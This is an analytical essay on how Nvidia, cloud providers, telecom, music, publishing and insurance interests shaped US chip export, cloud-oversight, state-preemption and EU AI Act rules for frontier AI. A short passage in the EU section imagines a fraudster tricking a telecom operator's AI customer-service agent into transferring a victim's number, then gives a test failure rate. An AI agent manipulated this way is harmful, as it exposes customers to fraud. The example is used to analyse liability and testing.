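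Nvidia clearly wanted the change, since it stood to gain revenue and Huang lobbied for months, but it is less certain how much the lobbying achieved. Nvidia plausibly caused a significant part of the change, given Huang's access to Trump and Teter's calls to Commerce. But the administration might have allowed the sales anyway. It had agreed a trade truce with China weeks earlier, stood to collect a quarter of the revenue, and had an AI adviser who already favoured the sales.

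The condition that capture be consistent or repeated is harder to meet. Nvidia lost on the H20 in April 2025, then won on the H20, the GAIN AI Act and the H200 between July and December 2025. It has been losing since November 2026. An industry that had firmly captured the Commerce Department would probably not have such a mixed record, though the industry might have captured policy for one period.

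The decision therefore comes close to meeting the test but doesn't clearly pass. The missing evidence is a licensing file showing that career officials advised refusal and their superiors approved the sale after hearing from Nvidia. The CBS headline describes the campaign as overruling national security concerns, but that isn't enough without the file. More evidence may come soon, as Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

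### What cloud providers must know about their customers

Rules for cloud providers could do more for frontier AI safety than export controls, because such rules could apply to training anywhere, including in the United States. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, even without seeing the model.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans and safety tests to the government. It also told anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and size. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Running at 40% of that speed, a cluster at the threshold would need about 29 days to do 10^26 operations. The government would have learned about most of the places where a frontier training run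 could happen, even if the developer didn't report the run.

Business groups objected to the order's legal basis, a Korean War law meant for defence production. Republicans promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, before Commerce had finished its proposed rule to make the reports quarterly.

In January 2024 Commerce separately proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The idea went back to an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so it was not originally about AI or especially partisan. Trade associations for hosting and cloud companies, such as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, objected that the rule would be costly, threaten privacy, and send foreign customers to providers in other countries.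 Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

Those objections fit the prediction that cloud providers resist having to check their customers, but Microsoft's position does not. In its 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, the company proposed licences for data centres that run the most capable models and a duty on their operators to know their customers. The earlier table listed such a request as something that would refute the prediction. Microsoft may have expected to afford the checks more easily than smaller rivals, as Peltzman's argument about compliance costs would suggest. Its investment in OpenAI may also have given it a reason to want the rule. Either way, the prediction was wrong about the second-largest cloud provider and would need to be limited to providers for which the checks are expensive relative to their size.

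| Proposal | What cloud providers or chip owners would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI, 2023 | Report the location and size of very large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Customer-identity rule, 2024 | Verify foreign customers; report some of their training runs | No final rule by the end of 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Identify customers who rent enough power for a frontier run; be able to shut the run down | Vetoed; SB 53 has no such duty |
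| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Limit computing power abroad; meet security standards | Never enforced |
| Remote Access Security Act | Get a licence before some foreign customers use controlled chips remotely | Passed the House in January 2026; not one of the three bills in the defence package |
| Remote-access clause in the AI OVERWATCH Act | Restrict Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips overseas | Agreed for the defence bill; final text not out |

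Every proposal that would have required companies to report domestic frontier training to the US government has failed. The EU's AI Act does require reports of large training runs, but from developers rather than cloud companies. Cloud companies benefited from the US failures, but there is little evidence that they caused them, because a new president revoked the executive order and the caps in the diffusion rule had opponents in many countries.

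Remote access has lasted longer as an issue because it concerns China. Export law traditionally covers moving a chip to another country, but a Chinese developer who rents the same chip in Malaysia can train the same model without importing anything. Scott told the hearing of reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The clause in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Republican senator Dave McCormick backed, is meant to close this gap. To obey it, a cloud company would have to find out who its customers are and who controls them, since a Chinese developer can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. Enforcing the clause may bring back a form of the identity checks that cloud associations opposed in 2024. But unless Congress broadens the clause, a provider would only have to look for Chinese ownership and could ignore a dangerous training run by anyone else.

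## Media, telecom and US state AI laws

In the US, only state laws place safety duties on frontier developers, so a federal law that overrode state AI rules in general would probably override those duties too. The House of Representatives passed a bill with such a provision in May 2025. Record labels, child-safety campaigners, Republican governors and AI-safety groups all opposed the provision, mostly for unrelated reasons, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Of all the episodes, this one comes closest to showing an incumbent industry, the record labels, protecting frontier duties by accident.

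### A freeze tied to broadband money

The House version would have banned states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems, except laws with criminal penalties. It was part of a budget bill that the House passed by 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The Senate could not simply copy this text. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But in reconciliation, the Byrd rule bars provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, judged that a plain ban on state laws was unlikely to survive this rule. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal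 money.

The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund for bringing fast internet to places without it. The Commerce Department allocates money to each state, which awards grants to the companies that build the networks. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that Cruz's text added $500 million for AI infrastructure and required any state that wanted a share to pause its AI rules.

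The two parties disagreed about how much money a state would risk by refusing. The first Senate text let Commerce take back BEAD money already promised to a state if that state broke the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). On 25 June Cruz released a revision that relabelled the freeze a voluntary "temporary pause" and, he said, left existing BEAD funding alone (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025)). Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee thought the revision would still halt the whole programme, because no state could pass money on to broadband providers until it certified that it was complying.

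Their example was Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and had already passed AI legislation. If the new $500 million were split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the programme, each would get about $9 million. So on Cruz's reading, Utah would have given up roughly $9 million by keeping its AI laws, while on the Democrats' reading it would have risked losing up to $317 million.

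Under the Democrats' reading, a telecom provider could have won a grant and then lost it because of an AI law unrelated to broadband. Providers waiting for money would have had a strong reason to lobby their state legislatures against all AI laws, including frontier laws that placed no duty on them. They also had a reason to dislike the arrangement, because a long dispute over certification would have delayed construction.

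### Tennessee's voice law

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the effort to remove the freeze. Nashville's country music industry had championed the state's ELVIS Act of 2024, and Blackburn feared that the freeze would block it.

Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the sound of the singer's voice, so a new recording that uses an AI imitation might not infringe it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act fills this gap by adding voice to the personal attributes the state protects, such as name and photograph. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf. The act also applies to companies that supply tools whose main purpose is unauthorised imitation. The freeze threatened this provision because it regulates AI systems fairly directly.

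On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and let states enforce laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Broadband Breakfast reported. The ELVIS Act is meant to drive certain AI tools off the market, so a developer could have argued in court that it imposed such a burden and the exception didn't cover it.

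Blackburn withdrew within about a day, citing "problems with the language". She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then sponsored an amendment to remove the freeze altogether. It passed early on 1 July, with even Cruz voting in favour. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

### Who defeated the freeze

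The 99 to 1 result makes the opposition look larger than it was, because supporters of the freeze gained nothing by voting for it once it was going to lose. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, attributes the result to how the provision was drafted for reconciliation and warns against reading it as near-unanimous opposition to preemption.

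The margin before that was much narrower. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47, and the vice-president would have broken a tie in favour of the freeze, so its opponents needed at least four Republicans. Blackburn and Susan Collins sponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley had been criticising the freeze for weeks, which left opponents needing one more. Blackburn was therefore one of a few senators who could decide the outcome, and Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had stayed with it (WPLN).

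The best evidence of the music industry's influence is that Cruz offered it an exception, which negotiators rarely do for a group they can ignore. But the compromise already contained that exception when it collapsed, so the industry's interest can't fully explain why Blackburn withdrew. Her distrust of the burden clause may explain the rest, and other groups were also pressing her at the time.

State officials probably had at least as much influence. Senator Marsha Blackburn cited opposition from 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors in her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. These governors could appeal to Republican senators who had no music industry to protect. Blackburn, who announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee a month after the vote, had her own reasons to defend the state's laws. Tennessee's attorney general had also joined her and Cantwell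 at an event on 18 June, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Child-safety campaigners also won an exception but continued to oppose the freeze. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that the freeze would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The association of state insurance commissioners opposed the freeze too, to protect its members' authority over insurers' use of AI. The compromise had no exception for insurance, and no senator is known to have made one a condition of support.

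AI-safety groups got no exception either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for rules on frontier AI, brought Republican state legislators together to oppose the freeze. In ARI's *GOP state lawmakers push back on AI law moratorium*, its adviser Satya Thallam defended state laws on children's online safety and "pro-innovation measures". The statement doesn't mention catastrophic risk. ARI evidently thought Republicans would find other people's issues more persuasive than its own, and the terms of the compromise suggest it was right.

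The music industry probably helped make Blackburn the leader of the opposition, while governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups made it harder for her to settle. The available records are not detailed enough to separate these influences further.

The benefit to frontier safety was large but easy to exaggerate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the freeze would have erased California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they took effect. That is true of the House version, but under Cruz's reading of the Senate version, California could have enforced SB 53 by turning down a few million dollars.

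### What the industries said about it

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from all five incumbent industries and many others, supported the House version. Richards (2025), a policy director there, complained of more than a thousand state and local AI bills and argued that a ten-year pause would give Congress time to write one national framework. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the freeze a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, though neither has much reason to care about it as an incumbent. Microsoft, for example, might have needed protection from state AI laws for its AI products, but not for its data centres.

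Nvidia's Jensen Huang took the same side when preemption came back in the autumn. He met lawmakers to criticise state AI laws during the same Washington visit in which he argued against the GAIN AI Act. "State-by-state AI regulation would drag this industry into a halt," he said, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. State frontier laws place no duty on chip suppliers, so his remark goes beyond the earlier prediction that chip makers say little about safety paperwork, but only heavy spending would refute that prediction.

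The telecom industry's position on the freeze is less clear. CTIA and Verizon had asked for preemption in March 2025, but no letter on the freeze itself turned up from CTIA, USTelecom or the cable industry's association. The budget bill also restored spectrum auctions, which mobile operators wanted more than anything else in it. Their association therefore had little reason to risk the bill, or its reputation with state governments, over a clause about AI.

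Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* reports that creative industry groups campaigned openly against the freeze, which they saw as shielding AI companies that use artists' work to build models. Coverage of the industry's reaction, such as Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025), also centres on laws like the ELVIS Act. Music groups therefore fail the mention test but do well on the fate test.

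### The executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and President Trump backed the idea. The leaders dropped it in early December. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband networks.

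For telecom companies, this was milder than the June threat because it left their construction grants alone. But the order also called for the Federal Communications Commission, the telecom regulator, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have replaced the transparency duties in SB 53 with rules written by an agency that knows mobile networks well but knows little about frontier models.

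An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days of Trump's order (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). But the order told Trump's advisers to draft a bill that would override state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI.

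These exceptions protect state laws from being overridden by Congress, so they help whoever benefits from those laws, not necessarily companies. The exception for state rules on data-centre infrastructure mostly helps communities that want to restrict data centres. The list did not include an exception for creators.

The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Utah and Florida, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a frontier bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

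### The bills of 2026

Blackburn produced the first full legislative text. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would codify the executive order and preempt some state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Under the draft, as summarized by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, large frontier developers would have to manage catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. States could no longer regulate how frontier developers manage that risk. The draft also has a title on copyright and training data. Blackburn had stopped an earlier attempt to override state laws, but her own proposal added federal rules for creators and developers. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, Manatt considered the draft unlikely to advance as written.

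In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws into national rules and added ongoing checks by licensed private verifiers. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating model development for three years.

The draft would have overridden state laws including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would preserve copyright law. But copyright is already mainly federal law, and owners have trouble enforcing it if they can't find out whether a developer copied their work. The draft was nearly the reverse of the Cruz-Blackburn compromise, because it kept the substance of the frontier duties but gave up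 a state rule useful to publishers and record labels.

More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to drop the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Seven weeks after the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its main duties:

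- Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and have revenue above $50 million, must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Those that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, must also retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records.
- The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.

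The bill would have barred states from adding new duties on frontier developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary does not list AB 2013 among the targeted laws, and that law's rules on training data seem to fall outside all three areas. Publishers may have gained from the redraft, though there is no evidence that they asked for it. The bill would also have preserved state regulation of companies that deploy AI, so telecom operators and insurers would still have had to follow state rules on their own use of AI. It would have restricted states much less than CTIA and Verizon had requested.

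| Text | State laws spared | Effect on frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| House freeze, May 2025 | Those with criminal penalties | Blocked for ten years |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Child safety; name, image and likeness | Paused for five years in states that took the money |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Child safety, data centres and state procurement, in the planned bill only | Left in force but open to lawsuits and loss of funds |
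| Blackburn's draft, 2026 | Some, with new federal copyright provisions | Replaced by federal duties |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | General laws; rules on use and deployment | Replaced by federal duties; state rules barred for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General laws; deployers and users; minors; procurement | Replaced by stronger federal duties |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Any that protect more than the federal law | Federal minimum; states may go further |

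*What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists nine organisations that praised the FRONTIER Act, none of them from the five industries. They are mainly AI-safety and policy groups, and several wanted changes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that, as the bill was drafted, the ban on state duties would stay in force even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, and frontier developers might then face neither set of duties.

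The November revision would reduce this danger. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", in which the federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). For example, if the federal law gave developers a week to report an incident, New York could still require reports within 72 hours. The full text isn't out, and when state and federal laws are designed differently, someone will have to decide which protects more.

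Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, still wants a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, he also suggested basing AI audits on the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That would give the companies on those bodies' committees more influence over what auditors check. On the same panel, Fiefia opposed broad preemption but would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

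The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trahan therefore needs either Trump's signature or the support of about 31 House Republicans and 11 more senators. Trump has wanted broader preemption than she is offering.

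### How the state laws changed on the way

Opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 came mainly from frontier developers, investors and technology associations. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected in writing. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the AI Alliance also opposed the bill. Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance, and its members included the chip companies AMD and Intel and the cloud company Oracle, though membership doesn't show that any of these three had asked for the alliance's position. The common complaints, mostly developers' concerns, were that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, discourage open release and have California act before Congress.

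In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several amendments, many of them in response to Anthropic:

- Civil penalties replaced criminal liability for false statements about safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, in place of a stricter duty to give "reasonable assurance".
- A planned state agency for frontier models disappeared.
- The attorney general lost most of the power to seek penalties before any harm occurred.

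All four made the frontier duties lighter, and none was specific to telecom, media or insurance. The customer-identification clause, which mattered most to cloud providers, stayed in until Newsom vetoed the whole bill. He said the bill covered only the largest models and ignored dangerous smaller ones. No incumbent had made that its main argument.

The bill's most visible supporters in entertainment were workers. SAG-AFTRA, the union for film and television performers, urged Newsom to sign it, as did more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures in an open letter. Their support shouldn't count as the media industry's position, because the studios that employ them have different interests. It is still striking, since the bill didn't address voices, likenesses or training data.

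SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, after an expert group appointed by Newsom had recommended something similar. The state chamber of commerce and technology associations opposed it again, while Anthropic endorsed it. Before the final vote, Wiener removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the revenue threshold for the fullest duties. Technology companies wanted fewer obligations, and removing the audit requirement weakened a frontier duty, but there is no good evidence that an incumbent industry asked for its removal.

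New York's bill was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Technology groups lobbied Governor Hochul against it. Her agreement with legislators in December dropped that ban, cut the fines by 90%, added the supervising office and brought the text closer to California's. Hochul agreed to sign about a week after Trump's executive order, so the threat of lawsuits and lost broadband money didn't stop her, though it may have made a milder law more attractive.

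In all three histories, frontier duties changed because of pressure from developers and general technology associations. Telecom operators, publishers and insurers had no comparable effect.

### The price of an ally

The compromise of June 2025 is the clearest attempt to win over creators at the expense of duties on frontier AI developers. It would have spared the ELVIS Act, at least on paper, while giving states a financial reason not to enforce a law like SB 53. Blackburn supported it for about a day. A better-drafted exception might have kept her support, because she had no commitment to frontier duties, which no state had yet imposed.

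Some performers in California, by contrast, supported SB 1047 even after winning protections of their own. On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA had sought on digital replicas of living and dead performers. The open letter supporting SB 1047 came out a week later. Signing a letter takes little effort, however, and Newsom vetoed the bill. In New York, Governor Hochul signed two similar union-backed bills in December 2025, then agreed to the state's frontier AI law within about ten days. Creators can evidently win their own protections whether or not frontier duties become law.

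A record label has less reason than an actor worried about AI to keep fighting a freeze on state AI laws once the law that protects the label is safe. Under the theories of lobbying described earlier, a watertight exception for voices and copyright would probably end the label's opposition, and perhaps win the votes of a few senators from states where the music industry is important. In 2025, when four Republicans could decide the question, such an exception might have saved the freeze.

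The same trade could come up again in 2027. If Trump demands broad preemption in return for signing a frontier bill, an exception for creators would be one of the easiest concessions to offer, since it would do little harm to frontier developers as long as courts rather than states decide whether they can train on copyrighted work.

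## European industry and the AI Act

While the American dispute over preemption is about which government should regulate frontier developers, European industry argued more about which companies should bear the duties. If a telecom operator builds a product on a model it has bought, the law can place duties on the developer that trained the model, on the operator, or on both. The operator might avoid any duty that the developer takes on. European companies that buy AI therefore had a reason to support rules on general-purpose models, but many opposed them.

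### What a buyer can't find out

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts companies into providers of foundation models (the usual name for general-purpose models in 2023), fine-tuners that adapt them, integrators that build them into products, and deployers that use the products. A telecom operator is often both an integrator and a deployer. It usually has few suppliers to choose from because, as Vipra and Korinek explain, the most capable models cost a great deal to train but little to run for each additional customer.

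Suppose a Belgian telecom operator pays for access to a frontier model and builds a customer-service agent on it that explains bills, changes tariffs and moves phone numbers to new SIM cards. A fraudster tricks the agent into moving someone else's number, then uses the number to get into the victim's bank account.

The operator wrote the agent's instructions, decided which accounts it could open and kept a record of the conversation, so it can check all three for mistakes. It can also have staff try the same trick 1,000 times. If the trick works 12 times, the agent's failure rate for that trick is about 1.2%. But the operator won't know why the trick works on the model, whether the developer has seen the problem elsewhere, or whether next month's version will be worse.

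| What the operator needs to know | Can it find out alone? | What the AI Act requires from the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did, and on whose instructions | Yes | Nothing |
| The model's weaknesses | Partly, by testing for tricks it can think of | Documentation of capabilities and limitations, kept up to date |
| What the model learned from | No | The type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it |
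| Whether other customers have had the same failure | No | No duty to tell customers |
| Whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Hardly | For systemic-risk models, testing and risk reduction, with incident reports to the authorities |

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) pointed out a gap in how the AI Act handles incidents involving models without systemic risk. Providers of these models have no monitoring duty after release comparable to the one for models with systemic risk, and the Act doesn't require the providers and their business customers to tell each other about serious incidents.

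The main duty of this agent's operator under the Act is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The operator would have many more duties if it used the same model to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* lists several that a small company can't meet alone. Such a company has no access to the source data, can't write the full technical documentation, and can't build accuracy and robustness into someone else's model.

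A developer can reasonably reply that it can't properly assess a model's risk without knowing how the model will be used. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry's association, gave the example of one model that companies use both to detect skin cancer and to assess job applicants. Skin colour is highly relevant to the first task but must not affect the second.

This is a good argument about discrimination but a poor one about catastrophic risk. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, the danger doesn't depend on what a phone company builds with it, and the developer is best placed to find and fix the problem before release. Testing once is also cheaper. If a safety test costs €100,000 and a model has 1,000 business customers, separate tests by every customer would cost €100 million in total, compared with €100,000 for a single test by the developer.

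### What industry asked for in 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. Two associations of telecom operators welcomed the focus on how people use AI rather than on the technology in the *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

In response to ChatGPT, the European Parliament added a new Article 28b to the text it adopted in June 2023. The developer of any foundation model would have to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on.

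More than 150 executives objected within weeks (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). The signatories of their open letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde* (2023), included the chief executives of Siemens, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, the heads of the publishers Burda and Holtzbrinck, and the chairman of the reinsurer Munich Re. They predicted disproportionate costs and liability for companies that develop or use foundation models.

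The executives accepted that a duty of care in developing models and safety testing before release "must be enforced". But they wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator. On the duty test, their proposal would have weakened Parliament's text, because a developer would have had no specific legal duty until the regulator wrote one.

The letter is also imperfect evidence of what incumbents wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) names Cédric O, a former French minister and an adviser to the French model developer Mistral, as one of the letter's initiators. Mistral's three founders signed it, as did Meta's chief AI scientist.

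*Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (Khubbeeva, 2023) sets out the position of the Federation of German Industries, which represents manufacturers. The federation wanted to delete the general duty to reduce risks, arguing that a developer can't know every use of its model. But it also worried that developers would monopolise information their customers needed to comply, so it asked for limited duties to share information.

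Banks wanted something similar. AFME, the association for Europe's wholesale banks, called model providers "the sole holders of technical knowledge" in *EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023). It accepted Article 28b as a starting point, but suggested that providers should "provide information on" their compliance rather than "demonstrate" it. Demonstrating that a risk has been reduced requires reducing it, but a developer that only had to provide information could admit to having done very little and leave the bank to decide whether to buy.

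Digital industry associations were more hostile to regulating models. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include American technology companies as well as European manufacturers, joined national associations in backing rules limited to transparency. Its *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) rejected a special category for "high-impact" models, arguing that nobody could measure which models belonged in it. Six software and internet associations took a similar position in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), but wanted the Act to create a formal way for developers to tell deployers about a model's capabilities and limitations.

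The clearest request for stronger duties came from small technology companies. Just before the final round of negotiations, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance published *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, which asked for compulsory outside assessment of very large models, identified by their computing power and their numbers of end users and business users. The Alliance's motive was commercial. It expected dominant developers to push the cost of compliance onto its members, and it wanted lighter rules for small European developers. This resembles Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, because self-interest led the small companies to support an audit that a safety campaigner might also want.

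Insurers asked for very little on this subject. In a joint statement in February 2023, Insurance Europe and other industries asked for responsibilities to be allocated properly along the supply chain, with freedom to do this by contract (*Industry groups call on MEPs to ensure AI Act is risk-based*, 2023). A large insurer might negotiate good terms with a frontier developer, but a small one would probably have to accept whatever the developer offered. By September, Insurance Europe's three main messages to the negotiators covered the definition of AI and the high-risk rules, and none concerned general-purpose models.

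SAP, Europe's largest software company, doesn't appear among the open letter's signatories, and I found no SAP paper on models from the 2023 negotiations. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, told the *Financial Times* in an interview republished by AI CERTs, "I'm totally against regulating the technology". SAP takes a milder position in its entry in Germany's lobbying register, *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), which it first filed in June 2024. The company asks for sensible requirements for foundation-model providers and a sensible division of responsibilities between them, system providers and users.

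Publishers wanted more regulation of models, but only on copyright. In November 2023, fifteen creative-industry organisations asked negotiators to make AI companies prove that they had trained their systems lawfully, as Agence Europe reported. Bitkom argued in *AI Act Trilogue Negotiations on requirements referring to copyright* that copyright didn't belong in the Act at all. Publishers were not entirely united, since the heads of Burda and Holtzbrinck had signed a letter against the Parliament text that contained the training-data summary.

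### The December deal

The negotiations nearly collapsed over the regulation of foundation models. At a Council working group meeting on 9 November 2023, several member states objected to any such regulation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). France, Germany and Italy then circulated their own plan, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Under the plan, developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Governments would impose no sanctions at first and would consider them only if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

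This plan was close to what the industry associations wanted, but model developers may have influenced it more. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that lobbying by Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha was decisive. The two groups overlapped, since SAP and Burda both invested in Aleph Alpha that same month. Both companies therefore had a stake in lighter rules for developers, alongside their interest in getting information from developers.

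On 8 December, negotiators reached a deal that went against the three governments on the main question. It made the duties binding and kept two tiers.

| Who asked | Request on general-purpose models | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Small technology companies | Outside assessment of very large models | Safety duties for those models, but no compulsory outside assessment |
| Banks | Information from developers instead of proof of reduced risk | Information from most developers; risk reduction for the most capable models |
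| German manufacturers | No general duty to reduce risk; limited information duties | As for banks |
| Digital industry associations | Transparency only; no upper tier | An upper tier, presumed to start at 10^25 operations |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Binding duties and fines, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
| Publishers | Proof that training was lawful | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |

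The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small companies, was pleased with the deal. In its response, it estimated that the computing threshold probably covered only three companies, all American. The numbers of business users and end users also became criteria for designating other models. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes the adopted solution as the one that Parliament and the Commission supported, so the alliance's approval doesn't show that it caused this result.

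Publishers were less happy with the deal. Three days after it was reached, EMMA and ENPA, the European magazine and newspaper associations, called it disappointing in *Agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Member states still had to approve the deal, and some were reluctant. Blocking the Act would have taken at least four countries that together had more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% between them, so they needed only one more country.

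In the *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders on the AI Act* (2024), the European Publishers Council joined more than 200 media and creative organisations in urging governments to approve the Act at a meeting on 2 February. Publishers backed a law with duties for frontier AI because it also contained copyright duties that benefited them, and they would lose these if it failed. The governments approved the Act unanimously, so it is hard to argue that the publishers' support was decisive, but they did back it when it was at risk.

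### The code of practice

The Act did not specify what a developer must do to assess a systemic risk or respect copyright. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that would answer such questions until technical standards were ready (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). Close to 1,000 people took part in the drafting, including developers, companies that build on their models, copyright owners, academics and civil society groups.

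The final version came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models, and gives special attention to four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its process is roughly as follows:

1. The developer identifies the risks its model could create.
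2. It tests the model, in many cases with help from independent evaluators.
3. It compares the results with limits it has set in advance for acceptable risk.
4. It adds safeguards, or holds the model back, if the risk is too high.
5. It sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model, and reports serious incidents afterwards.

The outside evaluation in the second step is the closest the EU has come to the assessment that small companies wanted in 2023, but signing the code is voluntary for developers.

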